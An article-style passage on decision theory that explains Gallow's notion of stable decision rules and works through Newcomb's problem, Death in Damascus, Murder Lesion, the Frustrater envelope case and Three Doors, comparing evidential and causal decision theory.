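# Stability of decision rules under uncertainty about one's own future choices

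## What is a decision rule, and when is it called stable?

A decision rule takes a description of a choice that someone faces and ranks the things she could do from most to least rational. Normative decision theory studies which of these rules a rational person would follow. Most rules depend on how much she values the possible outcomes and how likely she thinks they are. Some also depend on her beliefs about what she will choose. Under these rules, the ranking can change while she deliberates. An act may rank first while she doubts that she will do it, then fall to second once she becomes confident that she will.

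A stable decision rule ranks a person's options without using her opinion about which one she will choose. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow defines stability exactly in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* and proves that no plausible stable rule can satisfy the sure-thing principle, an axiom from the 1950s. Roughly, the principle requires that if two acts are equally rational supposing some event does not happen, they rank overall as they rank supposing it does.

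### Acts, states and expected value

An act, or option, is something the agent can choose to do. A state is a way the world may be that her choice does not cause. The act and the state together determine the outcome.

The condition on states is easy to overlook. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass an exam or fail it, so he had better not study. Passing is not a state in the required sense, because studying helps bring it about. Whether the exam is easy or hard is a state, because the examiners have already printed it. Suppose studying is worth 8 to him if the exam is easy and 6 if it is hard, and not studying is worth 10 if it is easy and 0 if it is hard. If he thinks the two equally likely, the expected value of studying (the average of its possible values,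 weighted by their probabilities) is 7, and the expected value of not studying is 5.

The numbers represent the agent's own preferences, and only the relative distances between them are meaningful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with someone who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If she is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on her scale. Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff can therefore be assigned the values 0, 3/4 and 1, or 1, 4 and 5, because expected values on either scale rank her options in the same order.

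Probabilities here are degrees of confidence. The probability of a state given an act is how confident the agent would be in that state if she learned that she was choosing that act. The student's decision to study presumably tells him nothing about the paper, so it doesn't change his probabilities. But a choice can be evidence for a state without causing it. If a medical condition causes both a habit and a later illness, indulging the habit is evidence that the illness will follow, even though the habit does no harm.

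### Newcomb's problem as two matrices

The standard example of such a choice is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. In Gallow's version the agent has $1,000 in front of her and may take it or refuse it. Yesterday a predictor forecast what she would do. If he forecast that she would refuse, he deposited $1,000,000 in her bank account, and if he forecast that she would take the money he deposited nothing. Given either choice, she is 80% confident that he forecast it correctly. (Gallow's verbal statement of the case attaches the deposit to a forecast of taking. His matrices, and all the figures he derives from them, attach it to a forecast of refusing, and only that arrangement makes the two leading theories disagree.)

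Two tables hold everything in this story that a stable rule may use. The value matrix, V, gives the value of each act in each state, counting one unit of value per dollar:

| V | He predicted taking | He predicted refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Take | 1,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Refuse | 0 | 1,000,000 |

The conditional-probability matrix, P, gives the probability of each state on the supposition that she chooses each act:

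| P | Given that she takes | Given that she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| He predicted taking | 80% | 20% |
| He predicted refusing | 20% | 80% |

Neither table contains any figure for how likely she thinks she is to take the money.

Multiplying V by P yields a third table. Write EV(A given B) for the expected value of act A, computed with the state probabilities she would have if she learned that she was choosing B. To find it, go along A's row in V and down B's column in P, multiply the entries in pairs, and add:

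EV(A given B) = Σ over states K of V(A, K) × P(K given B)

For the present case the sums are:

- EV(take given take) = 0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 1,001,000 = 201,000
- EV(take given refuse) = 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 1,001,000 = 801,000
- EV(refuse given take) = 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1,000,000 = 200,000
- EV(refuse given refuse) = 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1,000,000 = 800,000

| Expected value | Given that she takes | Given that she refuses |
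|---|---|---|
| Take | 201,000 | 801,000 |
| Refuse | 200,000 | 800,000 |

The entry of 801,000 is the counterfactual value of taking the thousand for someone who is going to refuse it. Her refusal is good evidence that the million is in the account, and if it is there, taking the thousand would have given her both.

### Evidential and causal decision theory

Evidential decision theory ranks each act by its expected value on the supposition that she chooses it:

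EV(A given A) = Σ over K of P(K given A) × V(A, K)

These are the figures on the diagonal of the last table, 201,000 for taking and 800,000 for refusing, so refusing ranks first. Richard Jeffrey, who developed the theory in the 1960s, held that preferring one act to another means preferring the news that one will do it. With these sums of money, refusing is better news whenever the predictor's reliability is above 50.05%. Gallow's *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* uses a game-show variant with a predictor who is right 51% of the time and a sure prize of $10,000. The evidential ranking still ranks leaving the sure prize behind above taking it, by 510,000 to 500,000.

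Causal decision theory replaces the conditional probabilities of the states with the probabilities she has now:

EV(A) = Σ over K of P(K) × V(A, K)

Let q be her present probability that the million is in the account. Taking the thousand has an expected value of 1,000,000q + 1,000 and refusing it has 1,000,000q, so taking is better by exactly 1,000 for any q. Her choice cannot affect whether the million is in the account, and either way she has a thousand dollars more if she takes the thousand. Defenders of refusing point out that people who refuse tend to be richer. Causal decision theorists answer that the predictor has set up a situation that rewards irrationality. This dispute has run for half a century, and the definition of stability does not presuppose an answer to it.

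### Where her forecast of her own choice comes in

The causal formula contains no term for what she expects to do, but the forecast enters through P(K). In Newcomb's problem her choice is evidence about the deposit, so her confidence that she will choose one way or the other affects her confidence that the deposit is there. Call her probability for choosing a given act an act probability. The present probability of a state is then an average over the acts:

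P(K) = Σ over acts B of P(K given B) × P(B)

Substituting this into the causal formula and collecting terms gives

EV(A) = Σ over B of EV(A given B) × P(B)

An act's unconditional expected value is therefore the average of its row in the third table, weighted by her act probabilities. If p is her probability of taking the thousand dollars, taking is worth 801,000 − 600,000p and refusing is worth 800,000 − 600,000p. At p = 0.1 the values are 741,000 and 740,000, and at p = 0.9 they are 261,000 and 260,000. Both values fall by 480,000 between these two points, but taking is worth 1,000 more than refusing at every p, so the ranking doesn't change.

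In other choices, the causal ranking of the options depends on how likely the chooser thinks she is to choose each one. Gallow's *It Can Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best* describes Amelia, who must pick one of two envelopes, *a* or *b*. Her fairy godfather has predicted which she will pick. If he predicted *a*, he put $1 in *a*, and if he predicted *b*, he put $2 in *b*. She is certain that he predicted correctly. If p is her probability of choosing *a*, the causal formula gives *a* an expected value of p and *b* an expected value of 2(1 − p). If she is 80% sure of choosing *a*, the values are 0.8 for *a* and 0.4 for *b*, so *a* ranks first. If she is evenly divided, they are 0.5 and 1, so *b* ranks first. The order reverses at p = 2/3. V and P are the same in both cases, which differ only in what Amelia expects herself to do. The evidential values are 1 for *a* and 2 for *b* in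 both.

Amelia's decision is self-reinforcing because whichever of the two acts she chooses is better than the other would have been. In a self-frustrating decision, whichever act she chooses, the other would have been better. A traveller trying to avoid Death faces such a decision when Death has foreseen which city he will go to. Both terms come from *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions* (Hare and Hedden 2015), which examines theories on which what a person ought to do can depend on what she believes she will do. Newcomb's problem is neither, because taking the money is better for her than refusing it, whichever she does.

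Isaac Levi denied that an agent has act probabilities while she deliberates. He held that deliberation crowds out prediction, so someone who is still making up her mind has no degree of belief about what she will choose. James Joyce replied that she may assign probabilities to any event, including her own acts. He conceded that betting odds are a poor measure of these probabilities, since a bet on what she will do may give her a reason to do it. If Levi is right, causal decision theory must get its state probabilities from a source other than the averaging formula. The rest of the discussion assumes, as most writers on instability do, that act probabilities make sense.

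### The stability criterion

Gallow defines a decision theory as stable if and only if it determines a total preorder over the options given only V and P. A rule can meet one of these two conditions, producing a total preorder and relying only on V and P, without meeting the other.

The first demand is that a stable rule use no information except what the matrices V and P contain. Evidential decision theory meets this demand, because the diagonal of the third table is calculated directly from V and P. So does the cautious rule that ranks acts by their worst possible outcome, which needs only V. Causal decision theory fails it, because V and P do not always determine the causal ranking, as Amelia's envelopes show. The causal ranking does stay fixed in Newcomb's problem, but a stable rule must meet the demand in every decision.

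A rule can mention act probabilities and still be stable, as long as it calculates them instead of taking them from the agent. Gallow gives the example of a rule that counts an act as rational when some equilibrium gives it positive probability. An equilibrium is a set of act probabilities at which every act with positive probability has the highest expected value. Anyone who knows V and P can calculate the equilibria without asking the agent what she expects to do.

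The second demand concerns the rule's output, a ranking in which "A ranks at least as high as B" means that A is at least as rational a choice as B. Such a ranking is a total preorder if it is reflexive, transitive and total.

Reflexive means that every act ranks at least as high as itself. A careless definition can violate even this trivial-sounding requirement. For example, if "at least as rational as" meant "has a higher expected value than", no act would be at least as rational as itself.

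A ranking is transitive if, whenever A ranks at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, A also ranks at least as high as C. A rule that places one act above another when it has a higher payoff in most of the states can violate this. Suppose there are three states, and the payoffs are 3, 1 and 2 for A, 2, 3 and 1 for B, and 1, 2 and 3 for C. A beats B in the first and third states, B beats C in the first and second, and C beats A in the second and third. The rule therefore ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A, even though it uses nothing outside V.

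A ranking is total if, for any two acts, at least one ranks at least as high as the other. One rule that fails this requirement places A at least as high as B only when A does at least as well in every state. In Newcomb's problem, it places taking above refusing. With Amelia's envelopes, it gives no ranking, because *a* pays more in one state and *b* pays more in the other. The rule meets the first demand and is reflexive and transitive, but it is not total, so it is not stable by Gallow's definition. Philosophers who think two options can be rationally incomparable will find the totality requirement too strict.

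A ranking that meets all these conditions orders all the acts from best to worst, with ties allowed. Causal decision theory always produces such a ranking, because it assigns each act a number and ranks the acts by those numbers. It fails the definition only because it needs extra information.

### Does P stay the same while she deliberates?

A rule is restricted to V and P because neither is supposed to change as the agent changes her mind. Whether P stays fixed depends on how she revises her beliefs. Gallow assumes in a footnote that she revises them as Jeffrey recommended, so that her act probabilities change, the probability of each state given each act stays the same, and everything else adjusts. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, calls this free updating and also describes a constrained alternative.

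His example is a would-be assassin who may have a brain lesion that gives people the nerve to shoot but also makes them miss. At the outset she is 75% confident that she has the lesion given that she shoots, and 12.5% confident given that she refrains. Under free updating, those two figures, which belong to P, never change. Under constrained updating, she instead holds fixed that 70% of people with the lesion shoot and 10% of people without it do. As she grows more confident that she will shoot, she must then grow more confident that she has the lesion, and P shifts. When her deliberation settles, the two figures are 87.5% and 25%.

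A shift of that size can reverse how a rule ranks the acts, even if the rule fully meets the definition. One such rule for pairs of acts, which Gallow and others defend, scores each act by how much its expected value would exceed the other's, supposing she chooses it. In Joyce's example, a successful shot is worth 10, a miss −10 and refraining 0. With the initial figures, shooting scores −5 and refraining −7.5, so shooting ranks first. The final figures swap these scores, so refraining ranks first. The definition therefore guarantees a constant ranking only for an agent who updates freely. Joyce thinks the constrained method describes the assassin better, though he admits he has no principled argument against the free one.

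Certainty causes a smaller difficulty. The usual definition of a conditional probability divides by the probability of the condition. If Amelia is certain that she will choose *a*, the probability of any state given that she chooses *b* may be undefined, which leaves a column of P missing. Unless she has conditional probabilities from some other source, a stable rule then lacks information it needs.

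### Other uses of the word "stable"

Much of the literature applies "stable" to something other than a decision rule. Rabinowicz, in *Stable and Retrievable Options*, calls an option stable if it maximizes expected utility on the assumption that the agent will choose it. Most authors follow Jeffrey and call such an option ratifiable. *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms 1990) describes it informally as "optimal if chosen". Spencer, in *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism* (2019), calls a decision problem stable when some option has the highest causal expected value both now and on the supposition that the agent chooses it. Writers on deliberation also call a set of act probabilities stable when further reflection would not change it, which makes it an equilibrium. Lauro and Huttegger, in *Structural Stability in Causal Decision Theory* (2020), borrow a further sense from the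 mathematics of dynamical systems and ask whether the decision situation fully determines the qualitative features of the deliberative process.

The senses of stability conflict even in Newcomb's problem. An act is ratifiable when its entry on the diagonal of the expected-value table is the highest in its column. Taking is ratifiable, with 201,000 against 200,000 for refusing. Refusing is not, with 800,000 against 801,000 for taking. Evidential decision theory is therefore a stable rule, although it ranks refusing first, which Rabinowicz would call unstable. Causal decision theory is an unstable rule that ranks taking first, the only option he would call stable.

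## How can advice change while you make up your mind, and is that a fault?

The causal ranking of Amelia's envelopes depends on which one she expects to pick, so it can change while she decides. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, traces the standard example to Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who presented it in the 1978 paper that introduced causal decision theory. Critics treat such cases as a reason to replace the theory, while its defenders think the cases show only that people should act on up-to-date beliefs.

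### Death in Damascus

In the story, a man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man rides to Aleppo that night, and the next day Death knocks on his door. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because he knew their appointment was in Aleppo.

Versions of this tale date back to at least the ninth century. Gibbard and Harper added an appointment book based on highly reliable predictions made weeks ahead. The man dies if and only if he is in the city the book names. He knows this, so he treats being in either city as strong evidence that Death will be there too.

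Suppose he starts by thinking that the book probably names Damascus. Causal decision theory ranks Aleppo first. But as he grows confident that he will go to Aleppo, he also grows confident that the book names Aleppo, and the theory comes to rank Damascus first. If he switches to Damascus, the same thing happens in reverse.

Gallow works through a lopsided version, in which Death has a tendency to guess Damascus. If the traveller goes to Damascus, the probability that Death is there is 90%. If he goes to Aleppo, the probability that Death is there is only 60%. Living is worth 10 and dying 0. Multiplying V by P gives these expected values:

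| Expected value | Given that he goes to Aleppo | Given that he goes to Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 4 | 9 |
| Go to Damascus | 6 | 1 |

The 9 is high because, if he is going to Damascus, Death is very probably there and Aleppo would have saved him.

Let a be the traveller's probability of going to Aleppo. Averaging each row by his act probabilities gives the causal values:

EV(Aleppo) = 4a + 9(1 − a) = 9 − 5a

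EV(Damascus) = 6a + 1(1 − a) = 1 + 5a

The expected values of going to Aleppo and Damascus both equal 5 when a, his probability of going to Aleppo, is 4/5. Aleppo ranks first when a is lower, and Damascus when it is higher. If he begins evenly divided, Aleppo leads by 6.5 to 3.5. If he therefore settles on Aleppo and becomes certain of going there, Damascus leads by 6 to 4. If he then becomes certain of going to Damascus instead, Aleppo leads by 9 to 1.

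Evidential decision theory compares Aleppo's 4 with Damascus's 1 and ranks Aleppo first whatever he expects to do. The ranking stays the same even when he is on the road to Aleppo and thinks Damascus would give him a 60% chance of living instead of 40%. So a rule can give stable advice in a self-frustrating decision, but that stability can't make the chosen act better than the alternative.

Such decisions can arise without a supernatural predictor. Gallow imagines a time traveller who wants to save the library of Alexandria. One of two Roman generals has orders to start the fire, and she can stop only one. She has read in her history books that the library burns. If she stops one general, it follows that the other had the orders.

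### Choices that confirm themselves

Causal advice can also depend on the agent's forecast without going back and forth. In a companion case from Gallow, a fairy godmother has left a cake worth 10 in whichever city she predicted the traveller would visit. Her predictions have the same lopsided reliability as Death's. The two formulas swap, so Aleppo is worth 1 + 5a and Damascus 9 − 5a. The two values are still equal when a = 4/5, but now the more confident the traveller is of going to a city, the more going there is worth.

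The causal ranking depends on how likely the traveller initially thinks he is to go to each city. If he is 90% confident of going to Aleppo, Aleppo ranks first by 5.5 to 4.5. If he thinks the two cities equally likely, Damascus ranks first by 6.5 to 3.5. If he starts at 90% and follows the causal ranking, he goes to Aleppo and has a 60% chance of finding the cake, although travellers who go to Damascus find it 90% of the time.

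A causalist (a defender of causal decision theory) may answer that the 90% is itself evidence, because a traveller who strongly expects to go to Aleppo is probably someone whom the godmother expected to go there. Gallow accepts that a person's starting forecast can be evidence of this kind, but denies that it always is. A committed follower of evidential decision theory goes to Damascus in this case, however confident she was at the outset that she would go to Aleppo. Her starting forecast has no connection with her choice, so it is not evidence of what a good predictor foresaw. Yet her trip to Damascus is irrational according to causal decision theory if her starting forecast for Aleppo was above 80%.

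Self-reinforcing decisions can arise from the agent's values too. Suppose she cares only about the well-being of actual people and must choose which of two embryos to fertilise. Either would grow into someone with a life worth living. Whichever she fertilises becomes the person whose interests count, so the other choice would have been worse. Causal decision theory therefore ranks first whichever embryo she expects to fertilise.

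### Murder Lesion

Few people have a firm opinion about which city the man in Damascus should choose. In 2007 the philosopher Andy Egan published cases in which many people do have one, and offered them as counterexamples to causal decision theory. In the case called Murder Lesion, which Armendt quotes, Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival Alfred. Hitting him would be very good for her. Missing would be very bad, because Alfred always finds out about failed attempts. She has trained well, but she knows that some people have a brain lesion which makes them more likely to attempt murder and also makes their hands shake when they fire. Most people who shoot have it. (The would-be assassin in Joyce's comparison of two ways of updating is a variant of Mary.)

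Joyce also assigns numbers to Mary's own case. A hit is worth 10, a miss −30 and refraining 0. Twenty percent of people have the lesion, and 80% of them shoot, compared with 10% of people without it. For simplicity, Mary misses if she has the lesion and hits if she doesn't.

In a group of 100 people, then, 16 have the lesion and shoot, 4 have it and refrain, 8 lack it and shoot, and 72 lack it and refrain. Of the 24 who shoot, 16 have the lesion, so its probability given that Mary shoots is 2/3. Of the 76 who refrain, 4 have it, so its probability given that she refrains is 1/19. Shooting is worth 10 minus 40 times the probability of the lesion, which gives:

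- EV(shoot given shoot) = 10 − 40 × 2/3 ≈ −16.7
- EV(shoot given refrain) = 10 − 40 × 1/19 ≈ 7.9

Refraining is worth 0 whether or not Mary has the lesion. If s is her probability of shooting, the causal value of shooting is about 7.9 − 24.6s, which falls to zero when s is 9/28, or roughly 32%. If Mary starts out thinking she is typical, she gives herself a 24% probability of shooting and a 20% probability of having the lesion. Shooting is then worth 2, so causal decision theory ranks it above refraining.

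Egan thinks this answer is plainly wrong. He and the people he consulted judged it irrational for Mary to shoot, since a person who shoots should confidently expect her shot to make things worse. He concluded that causal decision theory endorses an irrational policy.

Armendt's answer, which he calls the Simple Response, is that Egan has combined advice from one time with beliefs from another. Causal decision theory ranks shooting first while Mary thinks she probably lacks the lesion. When she finds herself about to shoot, she comes to think she probably has it, and the theory then ranks refraining first. Readers who imagine her situation change their beliefs in the same way, and Armendt thinks their intuition comes from this change. If so, the theory and the intuition agree when both are based on the same beliefs.

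He also questions why the deliberation should stop there. Once Mary has settled on refraining, she has good evidence that her aim is sound, and shooting is ahead again by 7.9. According to Armendt, causal decision theory endorses whichever act ranks first on the beliefs she has when her deliberation ends. It may end because she is tired or interrupted, or because she reaches the equilibrium of 9/28, where the two acts tie and she can pick either.

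The Simple Response explains why causal decision theory doesn't have to recommend shooting when Mary expects to miss. It explains less convincingly why people favour refraining. Armendt says that an aversion to instability could hardly favour one act over the other, but if Mary shoots, she expects to do 16.7 worse than she would have done by refraining, whereas if she refrains, she expects to do only 7.9 worse than she would have done by shooting. A person could prefer the smaller shortfall without having stopped deliberating at an arbitrary point, and Gallow's rule for two acts ranks them according to that preference.

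Joyce doubts that the intuition deserves much trust. He suggests that it may reflect the story's framing and loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Armendt grants that this is possible but points out that Egan's case emphasizes what Mary comes to expect, not how much she dreads missing. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that if Newcomb's problem doesn't refute causal decision theory, Egan's cases don't either. This is reasonable as a point about verdicts, since many causalists already accept an unpopular verdict in Newcomb's problem. But the causal ranking in that problem never changes, so causalists who are comfortable with it still have to defend advice that does change.

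Some defenders of causal decision theory try to reach Egan's verdict from within the theory by treating the options as intentions. Mary first forms the intention to shoot. This makes her think that she has the lesion, and because a miss would be much worse for her than sparing Alfred, it is reasonable for her to reconsider. She then intends to refrain. This makes shooting attractive again, but much less is now at stake, and a sensible person does not reconsider a settled intention for a smaller gain. If Mary can foresee all this, forming the intention to shoot would only waste effort, so refraining ranks first from the beginning. The argument depends on the unequal stakes, so it does not help a traveller who stands to lose his life in either city.

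### Two boxes and a safe envelope

Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, describe a choice with a safe option. The agent may take box A, box B or an envelope that contains $40. A reliable predictor called the Frustrater has divided $100 between the boxes so as to thwart her:

| V | He predicted box A | He predicted box B | He predicted the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take box A | 0 | 100 | 50 |
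| Take box B | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Take the envelope | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Spencer and Wells hold that she is rationally required to take the envelope, because the box she chooses will probably be empty. As her forecast changes, the option that causal decision theory ranks first may switch from one box to the other, but it is never the envelope. The boxes contain $100 between them in every state, so their expected values always add up to $100, and at least one of them must be worth $50 or more.

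They also give an everyday version, in which a commuter can drive home on either of two highways or take a ferry, which corresponds to the envelope. One highway is slightly faster than the ferry and the other is far slower, but which one is faster varies from day to day. Commuters tend to think alike, so whichever highway she picks will probably be the crowded one.

A causalist could treat the envelope as she treats the refused thousand dollars in Newcomb's problem. People who refuse the thousand also end up richer, and she doesn't think that makes them rational. Spencer and Wells answer with another case, in which the agent presses a white or a black button with either hand. One button is worth $100 and the other nothing, and a predictor has tried to put the money on the button she won't press. He predicts correctly 90% of the time for people who press with the right hand, but only 50% for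 people who press with the left. Pressing with the right hand earns a $5 bonus.

Pressing either button with her right hand earns her exactly $5 more than pressing it with her left, in every state. Yet people who use their right hand average $15, while those who use their left average $50. Spencer and Wells think she should use her left hand, even though a better act is available whatever the predictor did. In Newcomb's problem, people who refuse the thousand are richer because the predictor put a million dollars within their reach. Here everyone has the same $105 available, so a larger amount on offer can't explain why people who use their left hand do better.

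The example is hard for a causalist to accept. Many decision theorists think it is beyond dispute that one should never choose an act that does worse than another in every state, and they may trust that principle more than their reaction to the buttons. The envelope is easier to accept, because neither box does better than it in every state. In *Newcomb, Frustrated*, Borchert and Spencer combine the envelope case with Newcomb's problem to show how hard it is to defend both taking the thousand and taking the envelope.

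Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, thinks the envelope is appealing simply because it is a safe bet. He uses the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, which lets a person give extra weight to bad outcomes. The theory scores an act by taking the value of its worst outcome and adding each improvement from one outcome to the next better one, multiplied by r(p). Here p is the probability of getting at least the better outcome, and the function r represents the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the score is the ordinary expected value. Solomon's example of a risk-averse person has r(p) = p², so a 50% chance counts as only 25%.

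The probabilities p are the agent's present ones, so the theory is still causal. Suppose she thinks it 50% likely that the Frustrater predicted the envelope and 25% likely that he predicted each box. Then either box gives her a 75% chance of at least $50 and a 25% chance of $100, and its score is

50 × 0.75² + 50 × 0.25² = 31.25

The envelope scores 40 and ranks first. Solomon concludes that the case poses no new problem for causalists. Those who think this sort of risk aversion is rational can take the envelope, and those who don't can dismiss the intuition as they dismiss other cautious preferences.

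This explains well why the envelope is tempting, but it does not remove the instability. Suppose the agent becomes certain that she will take the envelope. If the Frustrater is right 90% of the time and his errors are spread evenly, each box then scores 45.25, which is more than the envelope. Solomon accepts that for nearly every attitude to risk, a box ranks first under some beliefs. With the same figures, he calculates that her deliberation settles when she is about 85% confident of taking the envelope and indifferent among all three options. He can only tell a risk-neutral agent who finds the envelope compelling that she is mistaken.

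Solomon's treatment of another of Egan's cases has the same limits. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths, and he is confident that only a psychopath would press it. Solomon sets the value of pressing at −1,000 if Paul is a psychopath and 100 if he isn't, with 0 for not pressing. While Paul is 95% sure that he is not a psychopath, pressing has an ordinary expected value of 45. The squared weighting gives it −7.25, so refraining ranks first. In Solomon's example, the probability that Paul is a psychopath is 5% if he refrains and 90% if he presses, so on these figures pressing ranks below refraining whatever he expects to do. If the probability given that he refrains were 4%, pressing would score about 14 for a Paul who was sure he would refrain, and the ranking would again depend on what he expects to do.

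Risk aversion helps less in Mary's case, where it changes the initial advice but does not stop that advice from changing later. With Joyce's numbers and the same squared weighting, shooting scores −4.4 when she thinks herself typical, so the advice is not to shoot, as Egan wanted. But once she is certain that she will refrain, shooting scores 5.9 and ranks first. Solomon himself says that risk aversion makes no difference in symmetric cases such as the original Death in Damascus, because both cities carry the same risks.

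### Permissions that lapse when used

Gallow objects to unstable rules without relying on a verdict about any particular case. When the traveller expects to go to Damascus, causal decision theory permits him to go to Aleppo instead. But if he decides on Aleppo, he learns that he is going there, and the theory now counts his choice as irrational. Gallow argues that if a permission disappears whenever someone acts on it, it was never a real permission. Prohibitions have the same problem in self-reinforcing decisions. When the traveller is 90% confident of going to Aleppo for his cake, the theory forbids him to go to Damascus, but if he decides on Damascus anyway, his decision becomes rational.

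Gallow relies on two principles, that choosing a rational act should not make it irrational and that choosing an irrational act should not make it rational. Together these come close to requiring stability. If V and P are held fixed, the principles imply that an act is rational on the agent's present forecast if and only if it is rational when she is certain of choosing it. Whether it is rational when she is certain of choosing it doesn't depend on her present forecast, so whether it is rational now doesn't either. When there are only two acts, this fixes the whole ranking. When there are more, it fixes which acts are rational but not the order of the rest, so Gallow's definition of stability requires somewhat more than the two principles do.

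Armendt considers a version of this complaint and replies that the later advice updates the earlier advice in light of new information rather than retracting it. An adviser does nothing wrong by changing a recommendation when relevant news comes in, though wavering for no reason would be a fault. Armendt argues that a rational choice should rest on all the relevant beliefs the agent has when she makes it. If the man now thinks that Death is probably in Damascus, it would be odd to assess his options as though he had no opinion about where Death is.

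On this view, both of Gallow's principles are false, because an act is rational only relative to a person's beliefs at a given time. The Simple Response therefore addresses the structural complaint, unlike the appeals to framing, loss aversion and risk aversion. Even if every intuition about Mary and the envelope were an illusion, causal decision theory would still give permissions that lapse when people act on them.

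But the agent can foresee the information that changes the advice, and Gallow finds this the most disturbing feature of the instability. The traveller knows before he decides anything that deciding on Aleppo would make him 60% confident that Death is there. If a human adviser knew that taking his advice would create a good reason against it, we would expect him to say so at the start. Gallow thinks a theory of rational choice should likewise take into account whatever the agent is already in a position to know she would learn by choosing.

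A causalist has a principled reason not to judge each act by the beliefs she would have if she chose it. Doing so sounds like evidential decision theory, and it seems to lead to refusing the thousand dollars in Newcomb's problem. But this worry does not apply to every rule that uses those beliefs. In Newcomb's problem, Gallow's rule for two acts scores taking the money at 1,000, its advantage over refusing if she takes it, and scores refusing at −1,000. The rule therefore ranks taking first, using only V and P. So causalists can consistently reject evidential decision theory without accepting advice that changes.

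Gallow also argues against the lapsing prohibitions in the cake example. The traveller is free to form the intention to go to Damascus, and doing so gives him good evidence that he will go. No rule about rational belief forbids him to gain evidence this way, and once he has it, causal decision theory permits him to go. So it seems that he may now form the intention and then carry it out. Yet according to the theory, going to Damascus is irrational while his confidence in Aleppo remains above 80%. Armendt's point about updating also applies here, but a causalist who relies on it must deny that a sequence of permissible steps, each within the agent's power, is permissible at the outset.

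Spencer and Wells see a different fault, which is that expected value can't always guide the person who is choosing. They think a standard of rational choice must be able to do so. To be guided by expected value, she must be able to know both which act she is going to choose and that this act has the highest expected value. In the envelope case she can't know both, because if she knows that she is taking box A, she thinks the money is probably in box B. They say she lacks "stable access" to causal expected value, where "stable" describes her knowledge rather than the rule. They still think she must maximize causal expected value when she has this access.

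This objection is structural too, but it covers fewer cases than Gallow's. It applies to Death in Damascus, where neither city looks best to someone who knows he is going there, but not to the cake case. There, a traveller who is 90% confident of Aleppo can know that he is going there and that Aleppo has the higher causal value, and one who is evenly divided can know the same about Damascus. The principle Spencer and Wells accept therefore requires different choices from two people with the same V and P. Someone can share Spencer and Wells's dissatisfaction with causal decision theory and still reject stability as a general requirement.

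Joyce's defence concedes more than Armendt's. He holds that before a rational agent acts, she must use all the relevant information that she can get from her own deliberation without any loss. She should not yet act on a ranking that she would revise on further thought, so the shifting early rankings never make an act permissible. This would answer Gallow's complaint about those rankings if deliberation reliably settled, though the agent must still act on whatever tie she finds when it does.

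### Three Doors

One of Gallow's examples shows how an unstable ranking can depend on an act that nobody should choose. The agent must open one of three doors, P, Q or X. (P is only the name of a door here.) Door P always pays $100 and door X always costs her $100. Door Q pays $101 if a predictor forecast that she would open X, and nothing otherwise:

| V | He predicted P | He predicted Q | He predicted X |
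|---|---|---|---|
| Open P | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Open Q | 0 | 0 | 101 |
| Open X | −100 | −100 | −100 |

She is certain that the predictor is right, so each act makes the matching prediction 100% probable. At the moment she thinks she will very likely open X.

If x is her probability of opening X, door P is worth 100 and door Q is worth 101x. Causal decision theory therefore ranks Q above P when x is greater than 100/101, or about 99%. At x = 0.995, for example, she is nearly certain that Q contains $101, and Q is worth just under 100.5, so it ranks first. But if she decides to open Q, she can be certain that it is empty, and then P ranks first.

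Gallow thinks she should instead reason that both P and Q are sure to leave her better off than X would, so she shouldn't open X. As long as she doesn't, there is $100 behind P and nothing behind Q, so she should open P. Causal decision theory also ranks P above Q when X is not available, but adding X, which is worse than both, makes it rank Q above P. Gallow says that such verdicts lead many philosophers to look for a stable replacement for causal decision theory, though he doesn't present this as a refutation of it.

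A causalist can reply that the fault lies in the agent's strange beliefs, which should be expected to produce strange advice. She is more than 99% confident that she is about to throw away $100. But the problem can also arise at much lower levels of confidence. If Q paid $1,000 instead of $101 when the predictor forecast X, it would rank above P once she thought there was more than a 10% chance that she would open X. Someone who knows that she sometimes makes careless mistakes might well believe that.

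Armendt's reply still applies. An agent who gives substantial probability to opening X also gives substantial probability to there being money behind Q, and it would be strange for her to ignore that money when she assesses Q. But she can't collect it by opening Q, because the money is there only if she opens X. A stable rule that ranks P first requires her to set aside what she now believes about the money behind Q. Causal decision theory lets her use that belief, but it recommends a door that she is certain will be empty if she opens it.

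## Can deliberation continue until the advice settles?

The trouble in Three Doors disappears if the agent keeps thinking. Once she notices that X is the worst door, she should become less sure that she will open it. Door P then overtakes Q, and further thought only makes her surer of P. Some causalists think that whenever a ranking is unstable, the agent should deliberate until more thought would no longer change it, and then act on the ranking she has reached. Solomon, who regards cases like Death in Damascus as an open problem for causalists, thinks this approach is promising.

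### How the probabilities move

Skyrms developed the standard model of this process in the 1980s. The agent starts with a probability for each act. She calculates the expected value of every act and averages these values, weighting them by her act probabilities. She then raises the probability of acts that are better than average, lowers the probability of acts that are worse, and calculates again. P usually stays fixed throughout, although Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, studies deliberation that gradually breaks the correlation between acts and states.

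Several update rules fit this description. One of the simplest multiplies an act's probability by its current expected value, U, and divides by the average:

new p(A) = p(A) × U(A) / average U

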